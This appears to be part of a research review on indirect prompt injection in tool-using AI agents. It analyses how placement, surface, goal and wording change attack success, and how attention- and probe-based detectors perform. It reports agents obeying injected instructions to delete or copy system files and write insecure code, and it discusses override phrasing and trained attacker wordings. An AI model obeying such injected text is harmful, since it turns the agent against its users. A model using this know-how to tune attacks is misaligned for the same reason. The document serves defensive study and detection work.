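The best test of token position in agents comes from an experiment that Jia and colleagues ran for another purpose. They moved the definitions of the agent's tools, which are normally in the system prompt, to the end of the prompt, after the newest tool result. They kept the tasks, the model and the source of the injected text the same. When the model first read the injected text, that text now ended about a quarter of the way through the prompt instead of near the end. The share of runs in which Qwen3-8B obeyed the injected text fell from 48% to 29% in banking tasks and from 68% to 54% in Slack tasks.

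A recency bias would produce this drop. But the new layout was also unusual, which may have made the agent worse at using tools in general. A fairer comparison would put neutral text of the same length after the tool result.

Injected text has more influence at the end of a surface, and *ToolHazard* found that it has more influence in later fields when a tool's response has several to choose from. These findings, too, are consistent with recency, because the injected text moves closer to the next action while the tool or document stays the same. Token position could explain these effects, although the last field of a response may also hold a different kind of content from the first.

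Differences between surfaces are harder to explain by distance. A README and a data file each enter at the end of the prompt when the agent opens them, so both are nearly the same distance from the next action. Guo and colleagues also tested the instruction at the end of the user's request and in a tool's description, two channels that an outside attacker would not normally control. Both come before every file the agent reads. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction in an average of about 76% of coding trials when it was in the request and 81% when it was in the tool description, compared with 26% for the README. Primacy might help text this early in the prompt, but models also learn in training to give these channels more authority because of their roles, regardless of distance.

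Two further results suggest that distance isn't the only thing that affects whether agents follow injected text. *ToolHazard* found that attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML, which label each piece of data. When Jia and colleagues let models reason before acting, which puts extra tokens between the injected text and the action, obedience to the injected text fell in Qwen3 but rose in Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama-based model from Nvidia. If greater distance always weakened an instruction, obedience should have fallen in all of these models.

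The differences between surfaces therefore look more like learned judgements about which kinds of text to follow. Several features could drive these judgements, because a README differs from a data file in its name, format, surrounding text and relevance to the request. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the name by giving agents the same file at the same step, named README in half the runs and something neutral in the others. Token position would be almost identical, so any difference in obedience would have to come from what the agent infers about the source from the file's name.

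## Wording compared with placement

An attacker chooses the injected text's goal, wording and position, so the effect of position needs to be judged alongside the effects of the other two. Odds again suit this comparison better than percentage points.

### Seven goals in four kinds of file

In their coding tests, Guo and colleagues used one fixed wording for seven goals. These are GPT-5.4's conditional ASRs for each goal, with the user's request and a tool description added for reference:

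| Goal | README | TODO | Code file | Data file | User's request | Tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the project's files | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Write insecure database code | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% | 100% | 97% |
| Copy a system account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a biased selection function | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a destructive command alias | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 67% | 100% |
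| Delete a system account file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 67% |
| Fetch a web page and obey it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

For the first goal, the injected text succeeded 86% of the time in a README and 19% of the time in a code file, a 26-fold difference in the odds. Within the README, the odds fell about 30-fold from the first goal to the third, and the last four goals never succeeded. Moving the text within a file changed the coding average by only about two points, a 1.2-fold change in the odds.

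This comparison understates the relative effect of position because it sets an average over all seven goals against the most extreme single cells. Averaged the same way, the rates range from 0% to 49% across goals, 6% to 26% across surfaces and 11% to 13% across positions. The order stays the same, but the gap between surface and position shrinks. About two thirds of the variation among the 28 rates for files comes from differences between goals, and 9% comes from differences between surfaces. The remaining quarter comes from chance and from interaction between the two, where the effect of a surface depends on the goal.

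Even if a README multiplied every goal's odds of success by 26, these rates would show some interaction between goal and placement, because goals very close to 0% would barely rise. The biased selection function does not fit this pattern. It succeeded 10% of the time in code files, so it should have reached 74% in the README, but it never succeeded there.

If Guo and colleagues ran each combination once, that cell holds at most 30 trials, and no successes in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. (*DefenseComposer* (2026) gives a limit of 8.8% for 40 runs, calculated the same way.) So the README may be no worse than a code file for this goal, but it clearly lacks the large advantage it has for the first two goals.

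The last two columns show that GPT-5.4 may still pursue a goal that has a row of zeros for files. It never deleted the account file when the instruction was in a project file, but did so in 66% of trials when the instruction was in the user's request. Only the last goal failed almost everywhere, and refusal may not be the reason, since the goal takes several steps and an agent could fail at any of them.

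The tool-use results reverse the ranking of goal and surface. For GPT-4o, differences between surfaces account for 72% of the variation and differences between goals for 8%. Guo and colleagues report results for twelve tool-use goals in four groups, which hides differences within each group, and GPT-4o had no rates near zero. Whether the goal or the surface matters more therefore depends partly on which goals and surfaces an experiment includes.

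### Changing the phrasing in a fixed place

The best-known test of phrasing is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which put four phrasings of the same goals in the same places and ran them against GPT-4o. Three succeeded in 3.7%, 5.4% and 5.7% of cases. The fourth, which presented the goal as an important message from the user, succeeded in 57.7% of cases according to one table in the paper and 47.7% according to another.

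The lower figure, 47.7%, is probably right, because an attack that chose the best of the four phrasings for each case scored 57.6%, which the paper describes as a gain of about ten points. Even at the lower figure, the fourth phrasing had at least 15 times the odds of success of any other. Addressing the wrong model or naming the wrong user cut success from 46% to about 23%, while getting both names right added only two points.

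Other tests have also found that one phrasing worked far better than the rest, as in the email task of Liu and colleagues, where five wordings succeeded in 20–25% of trials and a sixth in 70%. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* tested four framings of the same request in the first tool's output, with 20 trials each, and they succeeded in 25%, 55%, 60% and 75% of trials. The paper calls this range statistically non-significant, but it compared the other framings only with the one that scored 60%. Comparing the lowest and highest rates with Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.004, or about 0.02 after correction for the six possible comparisons. Phrasing therefore probably did affect success in that experiment, about as much as moving the text from the first tool call to the third.

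The justification for a harmful action seems to matter less than these differences in phrasing. *Beyond Instruction Override* varied the reason given in the injected text while keeping the task, source, location and harmful outcome fixed within each of 90 cases. Some texts stated the desired outcome directly, while others cited a false rule or misstated a fact. Average success across five models ranged from 12.4% for texts that misinterpreted a displayed value to 21.2% for false rules, a 1.9-fold difference in odds. Direct statements of the outcome averaged 15.0%. Each kind of reason had up to three independently written versions per case, so the differences are less likely to come from one unusually effective phrase.

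A phrase that strengthens one attack can weaken another. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev, a model that writes no text and instead chooses from a fixed list of actions, reporting a probability for each. They combined 30 attack goals with 17 user contexts to make 510 cases, and ran every case five times under each wording. Two added phrases, one stressing importance and one telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, appeared separately, together or not at all:

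| Wording | Runs in which Jev chose the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.0% |
| With the importance phrase | 2.2% |
| With the override phrase | 0% |
| With both phrases | 0% |
| Plain request, reworded conversationally | 1.3% |

The override phrase lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.032 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.060), and the importance phrase lowered it by 0.006. The original attack had raised that probability by only 0.043 above its level on clean text, so the override phrase removed most of the attack's influence.

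The results again depended on the attacker's goal. With the plain request, Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five runs in 11 cases, all of which had the same goal, a false emergency dispatch. The other 29 goals almost never came close to success, so the wording could reverse Jev's choice only for the dispatch goal. Across those 29 goals, the override phrase still lowered the probability of the attacker's action by 0.020, which a count of successes would not have shown.

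### Twenty-one wordings and 185 goals

*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest crossed experiment, which tested every combination of 37 applications, 185 goals and 21 wordings, for a total of 143,745 queries. Thirty applications used system prompts from real custom chatbots, and the other seven were standard research tasks such as spam detection. Model providers' usage policies permitted 86 of the goals and prohibited 99. Five wordings were simple, and the other 16 were complex and mostly drawn from attempts to defeat a model's safety training.

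Averaged over Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini, the success rates were:

| Application and goal | Simple wording | Complex wording | Odds, simple compared with complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real application, permitted goal | 62.3% | 42.7% | 2.2 times |
| Real application, prohibited goal | 17.4% | 11.2% | 1.7 times |
| Research task, permitted goal | 36.8% | 18.0% | 2.6 times |
| Research task, prohibited goal | 9.6% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |

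Wording had nearly the same effect on the odds in all four rows, although the gap in percentage points was much larger for permitted goals than for prohibited ones (20 against 6 in real applications). The type of goal had a larger effect than wording: permitted goals had 4.5 to 7.9 times the odds of prohibited ones, depending on the application and wording. Real applications had 2.0 to 3.4 times the odds of research tasks, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the applications' open-ended instructions, which let an injected request pass as another request from the user.

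These figures are averages over groups of wordings, so they understate how much the choice of a single wording can matter. The groups ranked in the same order in a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Permitted goals succeeded in 43% of trials and prohibited goals in 10%, while simple wordings succeeded in 32% and complex wordings in 22%.

Between 19% and 32% of the prohibited goals, depending on the model, failed in all 777 combinations of application and wording. Unlike the README's zeros, these results come from enough trials to put the true average success rate below about 0.5%, apart from errors by the language model that judged the answers. Cui and colleagues did not vary the position of the injected text, so their results cannot show whether any of these goals would have succeeded with a different placement.

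They also measured how much of the attention from selected heads in Llama 3 falls on the trusted instruction. This focus score was 0.63–0.69 without an attack, 0.47–0.51 with simple wordings and 0.36–0.38 with complex ones. Complex wordings drew more attention away from the trusted instruction, possibly because they are longer and more injected tokens can absorb more attention, but they succeeded less often.

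### Better wording against better placement

Guo and colleagues changed placement and wording in turn in the same agent. They first moved a fixed wording from a random surface to the kind of surface that had worked best in earlier trials, always at the end. They then kept the better surface and switched to wording from a model that they had trained to attack GPT-4o. One test set had goals that the attacking model had not met in training, and the other had new user tasks:

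| Change | New goals | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better surface, same wording | 25.6% to 34.7% (odds × 1.5) | 38.8% to 77.1% (odds × 5.3) |
| Better wording, same surface | 34.7% to 62.7% (odds × 3.2) | 77.1% to 81.8% (odds × 1.3) |

Wording made the larger difference for new goals, while placement made the larger difference for new tasks. The test sets had only 30 and 24 combinations of task and goal, so the smaller change in each column could be due to chance. The experiment also left out a fourth condition, the trained wording on a random surface, which would show whether good wording still needs a good placement.

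In a matched test on GPT-5.4 over 30 combinations of task and goal, the trained wording scored 33.3%, while three stock wordings scored 0% in the same positions.

### What a full factorial experiment would need

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors it studies. Here that means every wording with every goal, on every surface and at every token position, with repeated runs. Existing studies have done parts of this:

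| Study | Wordings | Goals | Surfaces | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, coding | 1 | 7 | 19 | Start, middle and end of each surface |
| Cui and colleagues | 21 | 185 | 1 | Fixed |
| Wu and Lim | 4, plus a paraphrase | 30 | Set by the 17 user contexts | Fixed |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 4 | 27 | Set by the user's task | Recorded but not controlled |

None of the four studies tested every wording in every position. Debenedetti and colleagues found success rates of up to 70% for injected text near the end of a tool's output, but the text's position depended on the tool, so the surrounding content and the source could also differ. Only Wu and Lim repeated every combination of goal and wording, running each one five times.

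*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) isolates one factor more cleanly by putting an identical instruction in either a tool's description or the tool's result and changing nothing else. However, moving the instruction changes both its source and its token position.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 26,220 attack runs, but a large sample does not make up for missing combinations. Not every attack fits every task, and the tasks differ in both difficulty and the surfaces they offer. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* describes its four studies as a factorial design, but each study varies one factor and holds the others fixed. The paper therefore cannot show whether, for example, a strong framing would still work at the third tool call.

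A modest version might use four wordings, five goals, four surfaces and three token positions, which makes 240 combinations. Ten user tasks with five runs each would make 12,000 runs per model, less than half the number that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. Each wording would have 3,000 runs and each pair of goal and surface 600, though runs of the same task are not independent and so carry less information than the same number of independent runs. Each combination would have only 50 runs, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7% even if none succeeded. The goals should also be ones that succeed at intermediate rates in a pilot test.

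## Measuring attention drawn away from the user's instruction

Hung and colleagues examined attention weights, which attack success rates don't measure. When a prompt contained an injection, some heads in Llama 3 8B, mostly in the early and middle layers, attended less to the trusted instruction and more to the injected one. They called this the distraction effect and used it to build Attention Tracker, a detector that flags a prompt when attention to the trusted instruction is unusually low.

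The detector works very well on short prompts, but it did little better than guessing in a 2026 re-test on agent tasks, probably in part because agents read long text.

### From attention weights to a focus score

Attention Tracker reads the attention weights of only the last token in the prompt, where the answer begins. For each head, it adds up the weights on the tokens of the trusted instruction:

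A(I) = Σ αᵢ, summed over every token i in the instruction

In the four-token example, suppose "Summarise this" is the instruction, "rhyme" is the data and the colon belongs to the chat template. The head gives weights of 0.61 and 0.08 to the two instruction tokens, so A(I) is 0.69.

The detector then averages A(I) over a set H of selected heads to get the focus score:

FS = (1/|H|) × Σ A(I), summed over every head in H

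Here |H| is the number of heads in the set. The detector flags a prompt if its focus score is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more injections but also flags more clean prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC on two kinds of text and still need a different threshold for each.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the code Hung and colleagues published uses a ratio instead of the plain sum:

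A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(D) is the total weight on the data, meaning the untrusted text. In the example the ratio is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.22), or 0.76.

The ratio leaves out the template's own tokens, which often include the attention sink. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink, 15% to the instruction and 5% to the data. If the sink's share rises to 90% while the instruction and data keep the same proportions, A(I) falls from 0.15 to 0.075 but the ratio stays at 0.75.

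*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio in a later detector for this reason. It also tests versions of the detector trained on five alternatives, including the plain sum. On reading-comprehension prompts in Qwen3-8B, all six versions separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly, so the exact formula seems to matter little when prompts are short.

### Choosing the heads

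Most heads show no distraction effect, and including them in the average would hide it. To find the heads that do, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences. They made 30 injected versions by adding a stock instruction to disregard the earlier one and say a different word. The trusted instruction was always to say a particular random word. After running all 60 prompts, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of A(I) for each head, and kept the head if

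(μ_clean − k × σ_clean) − (μ_injected + k × σ_injected) > 0

with k set to 4. The clean mean must therefore exceed the injected mean by more than four times the sum of the two standard deviations. These three heads, with invented numbers, show what the rule selects:

| Head | Clean prompts, mean (SD) | Injected prompts, mean (SD) | Left side of the rule | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.03) | 0.10 | Yes |
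| B | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.30 (0.10) | −0.60 | No |
| C | 0.40 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.02) | −0.46 | No |

Head B attends less to the trusted instruction when an injection is present, as expected, but the change varies too much from prompt to prompt. Head C's attention changes as much as head A's, and just as consistently, but it increases, so the rule rejects head C for any value of k.

In Llama 3 8B, the rule keeps only about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. On a set of short test prompts, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Setting k to 3 kept seven times as many heads and did equally well (0.985), while setting it to 5 left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

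Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no existing collection of attacks. Kawasaki and Lee object that the 60 sentences are a training set, since they determine which heads the detector uses. This dependence matters if the heads that respond to a short sentence differ from those that respond to an injection in a bank statement.

### Results on short prompts

Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main benchmark combined tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction with four types of attack, for 2,000 prompts in all. Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. On a second benchmark, from the company deepset, it was between 0.97 and 0.99. Two text classifiers trained to detect injections were less consistent. One scored 0.69 on the first benchmark and 0.90 on the second, while the other scored 0.97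 and 0.75.

The deepset prompts came without a trusted instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied a placeholder. They tried 14 placeholders in a small Qwen2 model, and the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98. It was 0.965 with the statement "today is tuesday" and 0.967 with a string of random letters. Neither placeholder gives the model a task that an injection could displace, so at least part of the signal must come from how the heads respond to instruction-like text in the data, whether or not it competes with a real task.

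Hung and colleagues also compared types of attack. They summed A(I) over all heads and found that the types with higher success rates drew more attention away from the trusted instruction. They describe this as a direct correlation between the distraction effect and attack success. The result is from 2024 and covers only small models and a handful of attack types. The strongest type combined the techniques of several others, so its length may explain part of the effect.

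The pattern does not always hold. Cui and colleagues found that complex wordings lowered the focus score more than simple ones but succeeded less often. A correlation across attack types also cannot show that the lost attention caused the model to follow the injected instruction.

Attention Tracker still detects injections well in short prompts on some newer models. Qin and colleagues tested it on four tasks with six models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, and its average AUROC was 1.000 on every model. Their own detector learns which attention heads to use, and in Qwen3-8B it needed only about ten per task to recognise an injection. In most of those heads, attention moved towards the data. A version trained on any one of six attack types also recognised the other five perfectly.

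Those attacks were standard, however. Gupta and Tembey tested Attention Tracker with a more varied set of attacks on two newer models and measured AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.71. On these models, Attention Tracker was much better at distinguishing clean prompts from injections the model followed than from injections it ignored.

### Why longer text lowers the score

Attention weights sum to 1, so adding text to a prompt, even text without an injection, leaves less attention for the instruction unless the new tokens receive none. If a head gives every token equal attention, a 20-token instruction followed by 50 tokens of data receives 20/70 of the attention, or 0.29. With 2,000 tokens of data, it receives 20/2,020, or 0.01.

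The heads that Attention Tracker selects are more discriminating than this. Suppose instead that a head gives each instruction token 50 times the weight of an ordinary data token, and that it treats the tokens of a 15-token injection like those of the real instruction. The ratios for the two heads are then:

| Data tokens | Equal attention, clean | Equal attention, injected | 50 times the weight, clean | 50 times the weight, injected |
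|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Even in the more selective head, the clean prompt with 2,000 data tokens scores lower than the injected prompt with 50. A threshold of 0.7, which easily separates clean from injected short prompts, would flag every long one. The drop caused by the injection also shrinks, from 0.40 to 0.07, so ordinary variation between documents could hide it. A new threshold for long prompts would avoid flagging all of them, but it would not make the drop larger.

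When Hung and colleagues lengthened the data, Llama 3's focus score fell, but so slowly that they considered the effect negligible. The heads they selected must therefore concentrate on the instruction far more than either head in the table. Their test used plain text like that in their benchmarks, but a tool's output can be much longer and contain many things that resemble instructions.

Results from long documents suggest that length does cause trouble. Liu and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on *LongPIBench*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

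| Documents | Clean documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 43% | 3% |
| CVs | 35% | 0% |
| Emails | 43% | 21% |
| Code changes | 23% | 19% |

The many false alarms and few misses are consistent with long documents pushing the score below a threshold suited to shorter ones. This dilution cannot fully explain the results, because more than half of the clean documents in every group still passed.

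Attention Tracker still ranked second among the nine detectors compared on these documents. Its accuracy on clean and injected documents averaged 77% over the four tasks. PIShield, which classifies the model's internal state at the last token, ranked first with 78%. It flagged no clean documents but missed 85% of the injected emails.

### The re-test on agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker in October 2026 on the same five models that Hung and colleagues had used. They first corrected an error in the published code, which added the start-of-text token twice for most of the models. This shifted every later token by one position, so the code summed attention over slightly misplaced stretches of text. The code also counted one token too many in the instruction and in the data.

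They used four collections of prompts:

- **deepset** has short, single prompts, with 546 for training and 116 for testing.
- **AgentDojo** supplied 51 samples from its banking and Slack tasks. The user's request was the instruction, and the tool result that the agent had just read was the data.
- **InjecAgent** simulates agents that use tools. It supplied 992 injected samples but only 16 clean ones.
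- **LLMail-Inject** comes from a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. It supplied 272 injected emails, and Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini remove the injections to make 272 clean counterparts.

With heads chosen from the synthetic sentences, as in the original method, the average AUROC over the five models was 0.97 on deepset, 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. The deepset result confirms that the corrected code works about as well as the original on short prompts. In Llama 3, AgentDojo prompts were much longer than deepset prompts, and the focus scores of clean and injected AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped.

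The heads selected with synthetic sentences do not fully explain the low AUROC on AgentDojo. When Kawasaki and Lee instead chose heads from AgentDojo's own training samples, the average AUROC rose only to 0.62, while the same change on InjecAgent raised it from 0.72 to 0.95. Something about the AgentDojo prompts made the rule itself unsuitable.

### Using every head

To find out whether the attention weights still held useful information, Kawasaki and Lee kept the ratio for each head but changed how they combined the ratios. Their method, AttnDA, uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard way of separating two groups that dates from 1936. It multiplies each head's ratio by a weight and adds up the results, with higher totals indicating an injection. Apart from a small correction that keeps the divisor away from zero, the weight for each head is

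w = (μ_injected − μ_clean) / (σ²_injected + σ²_clean)

The weights for the three invented heads above are about −231 for A, −10 for B and +375 for C. Attention Tracker would use only head A. AttnDA gives head B very little weight because that head is unreliable, and gives the most weight to head C, where a rise in attention to the instruction is a sign of attack.

The difference on AgentDojo was large in all five models:

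| Model | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, AgentDojo training | AttnDA, AgentDojo training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The attention weights therefore differed between clean and injected prompts, but not in the way Attention Tracker assumes. Kawasaki and Lee found that on AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B, or about 140 of 336, attended more to the user's instruction under attack. These heads held 27.1% of the total squared weight in AttnDA, compared with 1.3% on deepset and practically none on LLMail-Inject, where attention in almost every head shifted the way Hung and colleagues had described.

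The 41.7% may include many heads with no real tendency either way. Kawasaki and Lee found that about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when the training data was repeatedly resampled, and they do not interpret individual heads. The overall contrast with the other collections is more reliable than the exact percentage. Given that contrast, "distraction" is a poor general description of how injected text affects attention in an agent's prompt, since some heads may attend more to the user's request when the tool result conflicts with it.

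AttnDA could also be detecting length rather than injections, because adding an injection makes a tool result longer and the ratio depends on length. The problem is clearest in LLMail-Inject, where GPT-4o-mini made the clean emails by deleting text and sometimes left only a few words. A detector could do well there by measuring length. Gupta and Tembey cite a case study in which length, position and visual features could explain a detector's apparently high AUROC. Kawasaki and Lee do not report how well length alone would separate their samples. Replacing each injection with harmless text of the same length would make the comparison fairer.

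### From one kind of text to another

Operators rarely know in advance what an attack will look like, so a detector needs to work on text unlike its training data. Kawasaki and Lee trained both methods on each collection and tested them on all four. Each cell gives the average AUROC of Attention Tracker, followed by that of AttnDA:

| Training data | Tested on deepset | Tested on AgentDojo | Tested on InjecAgent | Tested on LLMail-Inject |
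|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| deepset | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| AgentDojo | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| InjecAgent | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.79 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.89 |

Excluding the synthetic sentences, the training and test collections differ in 12 cases. AttnDA did better in nine of them and tied in one, but its average score was only slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.75. On AgentDojo, neither method exceeded 0.65 unless it had trained on AgentDojo. The score of 0.94 therefore shows what is possible when an operator has examples from the same kind of agent, not how well AttnDA works in general.

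Transfer may have failed because agent prompts seem to involve a different combination of heads. Kawasaki and Lee compared the sets of learned weights for Qwen2 1.5B by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Weights learned from AgentDojo had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with weights from the other collections. Two resamples of the AgentDojo data had a similarity of 0.80, so sampling noise does not fully explain the mismatch.

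A more flexible classifier transferred worse. Kawasaki and Lee tried a version of AttnDA that also accounts for correlations between heads. With 336 heads, this requires estimating a 336 × 336 table of numbers from a few dozen AgentDojo samples at most. In Qwen2 1.5B, this version scored 0.92 on AgentDojo but 0.41 on InjecAgent, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for the simpler one. It had probably learned details specific to the AgentDojo samples.

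They also trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the last token instead of its attention. Its AUROC averaged only 0.58 across the same 12 cases. This suggests that attention ratios transfer to new text better than internal states do, but the comparison used only the final layer. PIShield uses a layer selected for how well it reveals injections, and might have transferred better.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also replaces fixed averages with learned weights for each token and head. It adds attention from the first few tokens of the response, so the model must begin its answer before the detector can produce a result.

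### Sample size and the cost of reading attention

The AgentDojo results come from a dataset of only 51 samples. If all of them were in the test set, split evenly between clean and injected, a detector that guessed at random would score between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests. Of the five scores from synthetic training, only Gemma's 0.83 falls outside that range. Qwen2's 0.39 is therefore not evidence that the focus score works in reverse for that model, and the large changes in Gemma and Phi-3 after retraining could partly be chance.

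The advantage of AttnDA with AgentDojo training is better supported. The 95% interval for its average AUROC runs from 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. But that interval reflects only the choice of test samples, not the small number of training samples. All five models date from 2024 and none has more than 9 billion parameters, so the re-test shows that the method can fail on agent tasks, but not how often it would fail in the models companies now use as agents.

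Outside researchers cannot run the same test on closed models, because only the developer has access to the attention weights. Even with an open model, reading them takes a lot of memory. Fast attention software processes the prompt in blocks and never stores the full set of weights, so Kawasaki and Lee used eager attention, which writes out a table for every head with one row and one column per token. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while storing internal states instead took 2.2 gigabytes. Neither attention method added more than a few milliseconds to the running time.

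The attention tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. For a model with 336 heads, a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces about 1.4 billion attention weights. A prompt of 32,000 tokens produces 344 billion, which would take up 688 gigabytes at two bytes each if the software kept them all. Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the last row of each table, or about 22 megabytes in total for the longer prompt. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing that row alone but leave it to future work. They tested only the banking and Slack tasks because their GPU did not have enough memory for the rest of AgentDojo, so a method that uses less memory would also make a larger test possible.

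## Whether the attention signal shows obedience or only presence

When an injection draws attention away from the trusted instruction, the model may be about to obey the injection, or it may just have more instruction-like text to read. Most tests of Attention Tracker cannot distinguish these cases, because they compare prompts with and without an injection and do not check whether the model obeyed it.

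Whether a model recognises an injection is separate from whether the injection is present and whether the model obeys it. In the bicycle-repair example, the request for rhyme is present whatever the model does. The model could recognise the request as an injection and rhyme anyway, or write plain prose without recognising it.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained an exposure probe, a linear classifier applied to the residual stream just before the model begins its reply. A turn counts as positive if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. They trained the probe on AgentDojo runs with eight combinations of task suite, attack wording and system prompt, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three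 were new. Its AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

A strong signal did not mean that the model resisted the injection. The probe worked about equally well on Qwen3-8B and GLM-5.2 (0.976 and 0.949), although Qwen3-8B carried out the attack in 24.1% of the runs in which an injection appeared and GLM-5.2 did so in 0.4%. Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them. The probe still detected these, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4 31B.

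To see what happened between detection and action, they took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 then classified the model's written reasoning and its next action:

| Reasoning and action | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but did not defend against it | 47.0% |
| Did not mention the risk | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 22.1% |

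These turns came from especially difficult settings, so the shares are not typical, but they show that a model can write that a tool result looks suspicious and still fail to act on that judgement.

Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B probes to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 across the test sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the probes that detect exposure. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the injection is already in the prompt but the attack may not succeed until several turns later.

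Even the exposure probe may not measure suspicion. Dong and colleagues compared its scores to each model's agreement with 128 statements about the prompt. The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. That statement could also describe a harmless instruction.

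### Five signals, sorted by outcome

Gupta and Tembey tested how five internal signals relate to obedience in two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks per model, each in a prompt that gave a trusted task followed by external content. A GPT-5.6 model judged in two passes whether the response materially followed the injected instruction, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. Qwen obeyed 800 attacks and Gemma 569. The rest count as ignored here, including those the models openly refused.

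The five signals were:

- Attention Tracker's score, which rises as selected heads attend less to the trusted task and more to the external content.
- The exposure probe, trained on AgentDojo and applied unchanged to the new prompts.
- A role probe, which measures how closely the model's representation of the external text resembles that of system text.
- The detector from *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a linear classifier on the residual stream at the last prompt token, trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones.
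- J-lens, a method from Anthropic that translates internal states into words the model could go on to use. A classifier then looks for attack-related words such as "injection" and "fake".

None of these detectors was trained on whether attacks succeeded. J-lens also used the first 20 tokens of the response, while the others used only the prompt. Gupta and Tembey compared each group of attacks with the same 1,000 benign prompts, which had the same layout, and obtained these AUROCs:

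| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the first three signals detected obeyed attacks better than ignored ones, and the last two detected ignored attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-lens measure whether the model recognises an injection. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and therefore easy to reject, while a subtler one may go unrecognised and still shape the answer. They suggest that Attention Tracker measures the injection's influence, because a model has to draw information from an injected instruction to follow it.

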